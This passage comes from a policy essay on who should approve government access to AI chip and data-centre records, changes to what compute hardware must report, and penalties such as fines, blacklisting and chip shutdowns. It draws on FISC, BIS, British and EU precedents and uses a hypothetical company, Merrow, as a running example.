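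The FISC has one judge on duty each week, and 7,413 search terms a year would mean about 143 applications a week. Reading them all would take the judge about 24 hours at ten minutes each, or about 430 hours at three hours each. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center used another 7,724 terms in 2025, so covering them too would roughly double the work. At the FBI's 2022 level, the judge would receive almost 2,300 applications a week from the FBI alone and could not read them properly.

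The caseload would be smaller if officials could run searches freely but needed approval to read the results, as Representative Jim Himes has proposed. In 2025 the FBI ran 1,081 searches for evidence it might have to preserve or disclose in legal proceedings, but looked at the results of only 245. Under Joel's narrower plan, the FBI's 839 existing sensitive searches would produce about 16 applications a week. At half an hour each, one judge could review a week's applications in a working day, although adding searches about protesters would increase the number.

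IPCO's targets show that an office can plan to decide urgent cases within hours even when it handles far more of them than the FISC does. But IPCO uses trained officials instead of judges, and they don't approve access to the contents of messages. The targets are therefore good evidence that independent approval can be quick, but they only weakly suggest that the FISC could work as fast.

A blanket probable-cause rule would be too slow for some searches and impossible to satisfy for others. With enough staff, the court could handle short applications under the existing test at today's numbers, but they might not be worth the effort. In 2025 the FISC noted that only 0.66 per cent of reported searches had failed to meet the test. At that rate, a judge would read about 150 applications for each bad one, though the prospect of a judge's scrutiny might also deter others. That low rate favours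 Joel's plan, because a bad search for a journalist or a politician can do much more damage than most.

### Passing records to another agency

An agency can avoid the rules on demands and searches by getting the information from another agency that already has it. The NSA tries to limit this by hiding the identities of Americans in intelligence reports. This protection extends to American companies, which count as "U.S. persons", so if Merrow were American, a report might call it only "a named U.S. company".

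An official at another agency who needs the name of an American in an NSA report must ask the NSA for it. A designated NSA official decides whether the requester needs to know the name and whether releasing it is justified, for example because it is necessary to understand the intelligence. The Justice Department and ODNI later review how the NSA shared information about Americans. Agencies frequently use such requests to warn victims of hacking, according to Nextgov.

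The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about attempted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This is plausible, because one warning may concern thousands of victims, but it makes the total a poor measure of how often officials ask without a good reason.

A compute agency could follow the same practice. If the energy ministry wanted to know how much electricity AI training uses, the agency could send totals without company names. If a tax inspector wanted to know whether Merrow owned the chips it had claimed as a business expense, the agency could confirm the number without sending the file. Another agency that wanted more would need the same approval it would need to demand the records directly. Otherwise a tax inspector could read Merrow's entire usage history because an export-control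 official once had a good reason to open it.

### Three levels of access to Merrow's records

A legislature could require stronger approval for more revealing records. The table sets out one possible system.

| Records | Approval | What the official must show | Later protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership: company name, owners, number and location of chips | None in advance, but she must log the request | A lawful purpose and a case number | An inspector reads a sample of the log every month |
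| Usage history: dates, chip-hours, accounts | An independent official | That she needs these records for a specific case | The company learns of the access when secrecy is no longer necessary |
| Workload content: code, training data, models | A judge | Probable cause that the content contains evidence of a violation | The company can challenge the order, in advance where secrecy isn't essential |

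On Monday the official receives a tip that Merrow let a barred foreign company use some of its rented chips in March. She logs her reason and opens the ownership details. Merrow has no foreign shareholders, but a barred company could use the chips without owning any part of Merrow.

She then asks the independent official for Merrow's usage history. He works outside her agency and sees her request but not Merrow's records. He returns her first request as too broad, and on Wednesday he approves one limited to the accounts that used the rented chips in March, their hours, and the countries they logged in from.

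The records show that an account in a country where Merrow has no office used 900 of the 6,000 chips for eight hours every night, or about 223,000 chip-hours in the month. The user could be the barred company, or a contractor testing Merrow's antibiotics while Merrow's staff sleep.

Usage records can't show which it is, so the agency asks a judge for permission to examine the content and orders the provider to preserve its data in the meantime. The judge allows a technical expert to examine only the night-time jobs and report whether they belonged to Merrow's project. The official gets an answer without seeing the designs. If Merrow holds the only key to the data, the judge would have to direct the order to Merrow, and Merrow would learn of the inquiry.

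These approval levels should depend on the record, not on where the government gets it. If Merrow's chips send telemetry every week, the agency already has the usage history when the tip arrives. A rule that covered only demands to cloud providers would let the official read the whole history without approval. She should need the same approval to search her own agency's database as to demand the records from a provider.

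Some searches begin without a suspect. For example, an official seeking records might want to find every company whose chips run at night for users in a particular country. The independent official should approve the search criteria and limit how many companies the search may identify. If it returned 300 companies instead of the expected ten, the official seeking the records would have to go back to the independent official before seeing their names.

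### Objections from officials and companies

Three levels of access could take up staff time that a small agency needs for investigations. If the agency makes 400 usage requests a year, and each takes four hours to write and one to review, they would take 2,000 hours in total, a little more than one full-time job. That burden is modest compared with the harm of wrongly exposing hundreds of companies' research schedules, but it would grow quickly if officials also had to seek approval for every ownership lookup.

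Delay may be a more serious problem. A smuggler who hears of an investigation can move the chips overnight, and a provider may delete usage data on a fixed schedule. A preservation order can stop the deletion. When chips might be moved, officials could open the usage history at once and seek approval within three working days, as British agencies do with urgent warrants. The approver should publish how often officials use this exception, since British police forces misused the "urgent" label until IPCO intervened.

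Companies could object that approval by an independent official does not protect usage history well enough. The date Merrow's training run ends may be worth more to a rival than some of Merrow's code. IPCO's 65 rejections in a year would not reassure Merrow. A company that expects to launch within weeks could reasonably want a judge to decide.

Requiring a judge to approve every usage request would give Merrow a more independent decision-maker, but a judge with hundreds of routine requests would have less time for the few that involve content. A better compromise would be to send a judge only the unusual usage requests, such as those covering more than six months or a company in the middle of a major training run. Joel's idea for the FISC could also work here, with judges temporarily taking over more of the decisions if inspectors found repeated violations.

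An approval system also creates more opportunities for leaks, because more people learn that Merrow is under investigation. The approver should therefore see only the request, and neither the approver nor the officials who use the records should be free to join one of Merrow's competitors soon afterward. US law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but prosecutors would first have to identify the leaker, and a log of everyone who opened the file would help them do so.

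An official could abuse even the ownership level by opening 5,000 entries one by one and building a map of the country's data centres without anyone's approval. The software should stop her after a set number, perhaps fifty a day, until the independent official has approved the rest.

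## Who should approve changes to what chips and data centres must report?

Rules about who may open Merrow's records protect the company only while the contents of those records stay much the same. A registry that holds a yearly chip count today could hold hourly power readings in two years, under the same law and with the same officials reading it.

### How reporting grows without a new law

A firmware update is the least visible way to collect more data. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a chip, and the chipmaker keeps updating it after the sale. An update that fixes a security flaw can also make the chip send its location. Lowering a threshold brings in new companies without changing the form. If a registry covers owners of 1,000 chips or more and the agency cuts that to 100, Merrow has to register its 500. A new data field gives officials another fact about every company they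 already monitor, and more frequent signals show them what happens between reports.

Nvidia has made changes like these under political pressure but without a new law. It first built its location check as optional software, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. In late 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the software. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report that credits the technology site The Register, adds that the software collects each chip's power use, temperature and network delay in real time, which would also show how hard the chip is working.

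The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that defends the Chip Security Act, calls fears of government surveillance unfounded. It argues that under the Act companies would hold the location data and alert officials only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit what officials see day to day. But once the chips send the data to Nvidia, a government could get it with a new demand, without any new equipment.

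### Finding a chip by timing its replies

In the timing check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but he can't make the signal travel faster.

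A 400-kilometre limit on a chip's distance from a server rules out China if the server is in Singapore, but not if it is in Hanoi, which is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. Network detours and congestion also slow replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip.

The check also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and another machine near the server could then answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Those tests don't show how well the method would distinguish between hundreds of thousands of chips.

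For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who had assessed such checks with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise stresses that all such estimates are very uncertain.

CSET compared five kinds of check and found that only physical inspections and signal timing were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other three were video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise still said timing has serious limitations and recommended inspections as a follow-up.

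That makes signal timing a sensible source of leads, especially for BIS, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as short of resources. But a location check can't show who is using the chip.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A company in Beijing can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays where its export licence says. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A company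 also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Jones Day points out that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability.

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and about 750 of them reach the threshold.

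If the 900 rented Merrow chips that the foreign account used at night were H100s, they would total 14.4 million units, which is over the threshold. The total depends on how fast the chips can work, not how long they are used, so one night would apparently count as much as a year. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres that share resources and balance their work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But a customer who rented 700 chips from each of two unconnected providers might stay below the threshold at both.

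Exporters must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have owners in the listed countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. To answer, the data centre has to know who owns each of its customers, so Merrow would probably have to disclose its owners too. A data centre that supplies only commercial recommendation software, such as software that suggests products to shoppers, doesn't need the new licence, but someone must report the use of this exception to BIS.

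The rule's coverage can expand in several ways without a new rulemaking. The National Law Review notes that BIS can tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Most buyers of advanced chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need a licence because of the smuggling risk, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The threshold also covers smaller clusters as chips improve, without any decision by BIS. About 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips are enough to reach it.

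### Comments after the rule takes effect

US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. The 2018 export-control law exempts BIS from that procedure. BIS invited comments anyway, but they are due by 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that already supplied listed companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February, or face future export restrictions. BIS will have only four weeks to act on the last comments before the licence deadline.

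BIS has a good reason to restrict chip sales without warning, because buyers would otherwise stockpile. That reason is weaker for rules that require customer checks and reports. Advance warning might give smugglers time to set up front companies, but they can also do that once the rule is in force.

Comments made after a rule is issued can still defeat it. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, also as an interim final rule. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster reports that it was unclear in the meantime which parts were still valid.

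Lawyers also dispute whether BIS may regulate remote access. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its limits on chip exports. That description is reasonable when a company ships new chips to a data centre, but less convincing when the chips have been in the same building for years and only the customer changes. BIS earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

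BIS also claims that an older rule already covered some remote access. In October 2023 it barred chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS now reads those words to include chips in, say, Malaysia that a Chinese customer uses remotely. If BIS is right, data centres may have unknowingly broken the law for three years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A company can prepare for a new rule but can't go back and apply for a licence it didn't know it needed, so any system for approving changes should cover new readings of old rules as well as new text.

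### What the FISC learned in 2011

An approver can also approve something different from what officials actually collect. From 2008, the FISC approved yearly Section 702 rules that covered "upstream" collection, in which the NSA takes messages directly from the internet's main cables. The judges believed the NSA was collecting individual messages to, from or about its targets.

In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA often collected whole bundles of messages. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, the list of emails may travel as one bundle. If one email mentioned a target's address, the NSA took the entire list, because its equipment couldn't separate the messages.

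Judge John Bates asked how many Americans this affected. NSA staff examined a random sample of 50,440 bundles from more than 13 million collected in six months. Bates concluded from the results that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of messages a year between people inside the United States, which Section 702 doesn't allow it to collect intentionally. In October he ruled that the procedures for handling the bundles broke the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major programme.

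The government then agreed to keep the riskiest bundles separate and to delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Bates approved the new procedures in November. He could insist on changes because the programme needed his yearly approval. But the court had already been approving the collection for about three years based on a mistaken description of it.

The sample was better evidence for Bates than the legal papers. If an agency wants to add a field to Merrow's telemetry, the approver should likewise see a sample of the data the chips will send, with an engineer's explanation of what someone could infer from it. A lawyer may describe a signal as "location data" without knowing that it also includes power readings.

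### British notices and the Apple dispute

In Britain the Home Secretary can use a technical capability notice to make a communications company maintain the means to help with surveillance. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to get any data, but the notice determines what they will be able to obtain later, much as a firmware update would. The Home Secretary must consult the company first, and a judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The company can then ask for a review, and it needs permission to tell anyone about the notice.

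In January 2025 the Home Secretary gave Apple such a notice. The tribunal later worked from "assumed facts" because the government wouldn't confirm the notice. On those facts, the notice covered cloud backups of Apple users worldwide and required Apple to remove encryption "where practicable", according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. In February, Apple stopped offering users in Britain its strongest cloud encryption, which prevents even Apple from reading their backups.

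Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. American politicians also objected, and the Home Office replaced the notice with one limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025 because the circumstances had changed, as Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Privacy International and Liberty have a separate case.

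On 19 November 2026 the tribunal found that the government had failed to show that officially confirming the existence of a notice to the public would damage national security, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The notice remains in force and its details are still secret. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) records that the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

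The law requires a commissioner's approval, so one must have approved the worldwide notice, but diplomatic pressure seems to have narrowed it more than the double lock did. The commissioner's reasons are secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely he or she examined the notice's reach. After-the-fact review has been slow. Almost two years after the first notice, the tribunal had not decided whether either version was lawful. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that the government didn't consult it enough beforehand. If Apple wins on that point, companies will have a stronger claim to be heard before a judge approves a technical change.

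In 2024, Parliament also gave the Home Secretary the power to order a company to give notice of certain planned changes to its services before making them. Unlike a capability notice, this order doesn't need a commissioner's approval. Ministers said they were asking for information, not a veto. Critics worry that if a company reported plans for stronger encryption, the government could respond with a capability notice. If the company then asked for a review, it would have to preserve the government's existing access until the review ended. The Apple case concerns capability notices, so it has not tested the newer power.

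Many of the changes in compute monitoring will come from chipmakers, so early warning would be useful. Nvidia, for example, could tell an independent body about a firmware version that reports more than the last one. Security fixes shouldn't have to wait for approval, so Nvidia could release the update at once but leave the new reporting function switched off until the body approved it.

### Australia's plan for independent approval

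An Australian law of 2018 created similar powers with less independent control. The head of an agency can order a company to give help it can already provide. The Attorney-General can order a company to build a new capability if the communications minister agrees. The company can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess that order, but the Attorney-General only has to consider their report.

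James Renwick, then the INSLM, reviewed the law in June 2020. He recommended that a new division of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal approve both kinds of compulsory notice. A retired judge would lead the division, and technical experts would advise on how a notice would affect a company's systems.

The government did not change who made the decisions. Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024, and the new one had no such division. Agency heads and the Attorney-General were still issuing the notices in July 2025, when Blight reported on police hacking powers.

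Before the company builds a new capability, somebody independent should consider once how it would affect customers other than the suspect. Defenders of the existing law can reply that approval of the notice would duplicate a judge's work, because officials still need a warrant to read private messages. But a judge who issues a warrant for one suspect's messages doesn't examine the capability's effect on other customers.

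The police had reported only voluntary requests, and no compulsory notices, by the time Renwick finished. Independent approval would therefore have been little burden. But it would not have applied to any case so far unless it covered changes that companies made voluntarily, as Nvidia has done with its software.

### Which changes need approval first?

An independent body should have to approve changes in advance only if they are material, meaning that they alter what officials learn about people or firms or how officials may use that information. If the body had to approve every correction to a form, it would have little time for these changes. The agency would record minor changes in a log, and an inspector would read a sample of them. The table shows how this rule could divide typical changes.

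| What changes | Approval first | Log only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | Switching on a function that reports more | Fixing a security flaw |
| Threshold | Lowering it so that more companies must report | Rewriting it in a different unit |
| Data fields | Adding the names of a company's customers | Splitting the address into two boxes |
| Timing | Replacing yearly reports with weekly ones | Moving the deadline by three days |
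| Readers | Giving tax inspectors access | Replacing an official who has left |
| Analysis | Ranking companies by suspicion | Correcting a sum that counted chips twice |

The body should compare each change with the last version it approved, not with the version the change replaces. Otherwise an agency could go from yearly to monthly, weekly and finally daily signals and call every step minor.

Suppose Merrow's government first wants hourly location signals instead of monthly ones. Merrow's 500 chips would send about 4.4 million signals a year instead of 6,000. The extra signals would rarely reveal a new location, because companies seldom move their chips, but they would show when Merrow switches chips on or off, and perhaps when its network is busy. The change is material if the agency receives every signal, but probably minor if the data centre keeps the hourly signals and sends only a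 monthly statement that no chip has left the country.

The agency then asks for power readings, to check that the chips are running. This change is material even though it adds only one field. Gargiulo could distinguish training from other work using the power draw of a single chip, so frequent readings could show when Merrow begins training a new model. A monthly total would show only roughly how busy the chips had been. The approver should therefore decide both whether to allow readings and how often they may be taken.

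In the last change, the agency installs software that labels each workload as training, ordinary use of a finished model or something else. The software may need no new data, because the agency already has the power readings, but the change is still material because officials would learn facts they couldn't have worked out by hand for thousands of companies. The FISC took a similar view in March 2026, when it reportedly held that filtering messages the agencies already had was a new search.

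The software would also make mistakes. Suppose it checks 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are training runs that the owners should have reported, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It finds 95 of the unreported runs but also flags 495 workloads that broke no rule, so about 84 per cent of its 590 alarms are false. Before approving the software, the independent body should ask for tests on real workloads and forbid officials to open a company's usage history because of an alarm alone. A routine update that makes the labels more accurate could just be recorded in the log, but a new label for "drug design" would need approval, because it would pick out companies like Merrow.

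### Who decides what is material?

The agency knows about a planned change first, but it can save time by calling the change minor. Merrow has the opposite interest and might call every change material in order to delay it. The independent body has neither interest, but it can't judge changes it hasn't heard about.

Legislators can settle the clearest cases in advance by listing changes that always need approval, such as new data fields, more frequent signals and new readers of the data. The agency would classify the rest, and the independent body could overrule it. That power matters most when definitions are disputed. In the Netherlands, for example, ministers and supervisors argued for months over which kinds of automated analysis the law covered.

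Sampling won't reliably catch a single misclassified change. An inspector who reads a fifth of the logged changes has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, and if there are five, about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspector should read every logged change that affects what chips send or how software analyses it, and sample only the others. An inspector who finds a material change in the log should be able to suspend it until the independent body decides, much as Dutch supervisors can stop part of an operation already running.

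The independent official who approves access to usage histories could also approve most material changes. She would need her own engineers and should hear from companies before she decides. A judge should instead approve any change that the agency wants to keep secret or that could expose the contents of a workload. In an emergency, the agency could make a change at once, but the change would lapse after 60 days without approval. Under such a limit, the reporting duties in the BIS rule would have lasted until 18 January 2027 unless an independent body had approved them.

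Companies may notice a change before inspectors do. If Merrow's engineers discovered that a firmware update had started sending power readings, the law should let them tell the independent body, even if the agency had ordered them to keep the change secret. Apple needed the British government's permission to discuss its case with American officials, and two members of Congress complained to the tribunal that this permission didn't cover Congress.

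## Who should check penalties, suspensions and shutdowns?

A company knows immediately when an agency fines it or cuts off its chips, so the main question is whether its objection can wait until after the agency acts. That depends on how much of the damage a later ruling could reverse. The table starts with the actions easiest to undo.

| Action | Does the power exist? | What a later ruling can restore |
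| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning letter | Yes | Nearly everything |
| Demand for an explanation | Yes | Nothing already disclosed, though little else is lost |
| Fine | Yes | The money |
| Refusal of an export licence | Yes | The licence, but perhaps not the customer |
| Trade blacklisting | Yes, on the US Entity List | The company's legal status, but perhaps not its suppliers |
| Cut-off from cloud service | Partly | Access, but not the lost weeks |
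| Remote disabling of chips | Only proposed | Everything or nothing, depending on the design |

The order is only approximate, since a large fine can bankrupt a small company before it wins its appeal.

The power to cut off cloud customers "partly" exists, because US financial sanctions already forbid American companies from serving anyone on the Treasury's main blacklist. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule on foreign cloud customers would add a more direct power to close accounts. BIS has less legal authority to draw on. Its November 2026 rule narrows, but doesn't wholly reverse, its old view that cloud computing falls outside its rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

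No US or EU law in force requires AI chips to have an off switch. In 2024, the researcher James Petrie published a design for one, called offline licensing. The chip's firmware would check for a current licence signed by a regulator and stop the chip from working without one. To disable a chip, the regulator would let its licence expire. Nvidia's head of security objected in 2025 that built-in kill switches would give hackers a target. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing them, but a stolen signing key would be dangerous.

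### Orders without a hearing

BIS can act fastest with a temporary denial order, which bars a company from trading in goods covered by US export rules. Suppose investigators hear that a trader in Rotterdam is about to send 400 chips to a barred buyer. They ask BIS's Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement to sign an order, and nobody tells the trader until the order is in force.

The investigators must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation. The eCFR's *Temporary denials* defines that word broadly. A violation can be imminent because it is likely, even if nobody knows when it will happen, and BIS can point to earlier deliberate or covert conduct. BIS must publish the order, which must describe the expected violation and explain why there was no hearing.

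A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days. If BIS wants to renew it, the company can object in writing and insist on a hearing, but the Assistant Secretary who signed the first order also decides on the renewal. Each renewal can last another 180 days, or a year where there is a pattern of violations, and BIS can renew an order any number of times. BIS first issued an order against the Russian carrier Ural Airlines in October 2022. It renewed the order three times and in September 2025 began the process for a fourth renewal, according to BIS's *URAL Airlines JSC TDO Renewal Order*. Continuing violations can justify repeated renewals, but an order needs a stronger check the longer it lasts.

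A company can appeal the order at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the government. The judge is the only person outside BIS who reviews the order and can't lift it, but has ten working days to recommend a result. The Under Secretary who runs BIS then has five working days to accept, change or reject the recommendation. The order stays in force throughout the appeal.

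In August 2022, BIS issued an order against Hans De Geetere, a Belgian businessman, and his company, accusing him of obtaining goods under false pretences for prohibited users. The order expired in February 2023. De Geetere appealed in 2026, citing new evidence from the Belgian government. The judge recommended dismissing the case because there was no longer an order to cancel, and the Under Secretary agreed, according to the Federal Register's *In the Matter of: Hans De Geetere* (2026).

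The dismissal isn't surprising, because De Geetere had waited a long time and BIS had meanwhile put him on the Entity List. More troubling, the judge wrote that even if BIS had been wrong and the order were still in force, he couldn't make BIS pay costs, hand over documents, erase its records or publish a correction. The timetable also failed, because a gap in Homeland Security funding left the appeal unassigned for 83 days. For a company still under a 180-day order, that would have been nearly half the order's length.

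The same kind of delay would be worse with offline licensing. If the licensing office closed for 83 days, law-abiding owners' chips would stop working as their licences ran out.

### Fines and the right to a jury

Before BIS can impose even a small fine, the U.S. Code's *Penalties* requires it to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing on the record. BIS sends a charging letter, the company answers, and an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision to the Under Secretary. The same procedure applies if BIS wants to revoke a licence or ban exports as a punishment. A company can, however, lose its export rights for 180 days without a hearing.

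The maximum fine per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. That sum was $374,474 in January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. A $20 million illegal chip sale could bring a $40 million fine. In about a year, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for technology smuggling, including $252 million from the equipment maker Applied Materials, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*.

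BIS claims that an older rule already covered some remote use of chips, which may lead to more cases. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS advising companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Self-reporting can reduce a fine, but a company that read the old rule differently would have to report as a violation something it doesn't think was illegal.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court put many agency fines in doubt. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud through an in-house process. The court held that he was entitled to a jury because the fine was a punishment and the charge closely resembled fraud claims that juries had long decided. It kept an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of cases that agencies may decide themselves. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade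 Compliance Flash*, written after the ruling, said it was unclear whether the exception covers national security penalties such as those BIS imposes.

A second ruling, in June 2026, showed one way around the problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The justices upheld the procedure, eight to one, because the FCC can't collect an unpaid fine itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The Justice Department has to sue, and a jury then decides the facts afresh. Until then, the fine accrues no interest and the FCC can't use it against the company. In *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026), Orbea interprets the decision as a sign that the court wants to limit *Jarkesy*, though his organisation represented supporters of the FCC in the case.

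BIS probably can't rely on the AT&T ruling, because BIS's rules let it make a company's export licences depend on paying a penalty. It has a better argument under the public-rights exception, which covers foreign commerce. Appeal courts have also been more favorable to agencies that enforce technical rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) reports that one court let the aviation regulator fine a paint company over the transport of hazardous goods, but stopped the Labor Department from fining a farm over foreign workers' conditions because the claim was too similar to one for breach of contract.

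On that reasoning, a fine for exporting chips above a performance limit looks fairly safe, but a fine for lying on a licence application looks more like a penalty for fraud. The farm case may settle some of this. The Supreme Court heard it on 10 November 2026, and SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* still listed it as undecided.

A jury trial would delay a fine by months or years, but this does little harm. The government loses some interest on the money, and a company with assets in the country can still pay after the trial.

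### The Entity List

Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to anyone on BIS's Entity List. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on it, according to BIS. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy. It normally votes within 30 days of a proposal, without first giving the company a hearing. A department that loses the vote can appeal to a higher committee.

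A listed company can ask the same committee in writing to remove it. Under BIS's guidance on removal, the committee has 30 days to answer after an internal review that may take longer, and its answer is final. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removal needs a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a mistaken entry in place.

Courts are a weak check on export-control decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts most of these decisions from the statute that lets judges review whether an agency had good reasons. A similar exemption in an earlier law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on fair procedure. Companies can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The textile maker Changji Esquel made the second argument after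 BIS listed it over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, but an appeals court rejected it in 2022.

The phone maker Xiaomi did much better in 2021 when it challenged a different blacklist, which the Defense Department kept and which was open to ordinary court review. A judge found the evidence too weak and suspended the listing within two months. The cases differ in their facts, but Xiaomi won because a judge could examine whether the department had supported its claim. A wrongly listed chip buyer normally can't get a court to do the same.

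PCLOB and the INSLM advise on programmes and laws, so neither could take Merrow off a list, refund its fine or order a provider to reconnect it.

### The European Commission and AI models

The European Union gives companies a firmer right to be heard. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These powers apply to models, not chips, and probably wouldn't cover a model that only designs antibiotics.

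Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can first demand documents from a model's developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers who break the rules or refuse access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

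The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a restriction. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

The European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model without advance approval from an outside body. It investigates, hears the developer and decides. The developer can then go to the EU's courts, which can annul a restriction and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. This after-the-fact check is much better than the American one because the people who make the final ruling don't work for the enforcer. It is also slow, and a developer whose model is off the market for a year has lost most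 of the model's commercial life.

### Asset freezes without a warrant

American courts have sometimes required an early check when the government freezes property. In February 2006 the US Treasury, without a warrant, froze the money of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the charity was funding Hamas. In 2009 a federal judge, James Carr, ruled that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so the Treasury should have shown a judge probable cause. He also found that the Treasury had not given KindHearts adequate notice of the accusations or a real chance to answer them. The charity later settled, gave its remaining money to other charities and dissolved.

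The Treasury froze the assets of another charity, the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation in Oregon, in 2004. For seven months it told the charity only one of its three reasons. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the Treasury had needed a warrant. The judges also faulted it for keeping its evidence secret without offering a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with security clearance. But they found enough evidence to uphold the charity's terrorist designation, and decided that better notice wouldn't have changed the result.

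Both charities won on procedure but gained little from it, which is a good reason to insist on the right procedure at the start. The rulings aren't binding nationwide, and judges in Washington had earlier held that such freezes weren't seizures. It is also unclear whether the rulings would protect a cloud customer. An order that locked Merrow out of its stored data would be much like a freeze on a bank account, but one that only stopped the provider from renting it more chips would be more like a trade restriction.

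### Three days or for good

When the Constitution requires a fair hearing but doesn't say when, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing written evidence, and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court found that sufficient. It weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
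- how likely a mistake is, and how far a further safeguard would reduce that risk
- what the safeguard would cost the government, including any harm from delay

Suppose the agency wants to suspend all 6,000 of Merrow's rented chips for three days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Merrow loses 432,000 chip-hours worth $864,000. It can resume training from its last saved copy of the model if the chips are still there. Now suppose the agency wants to disable the 500 chips Merrow owns by burning out a circuit in each. At $30,000 a chip, that destroys $15 million of equipment.

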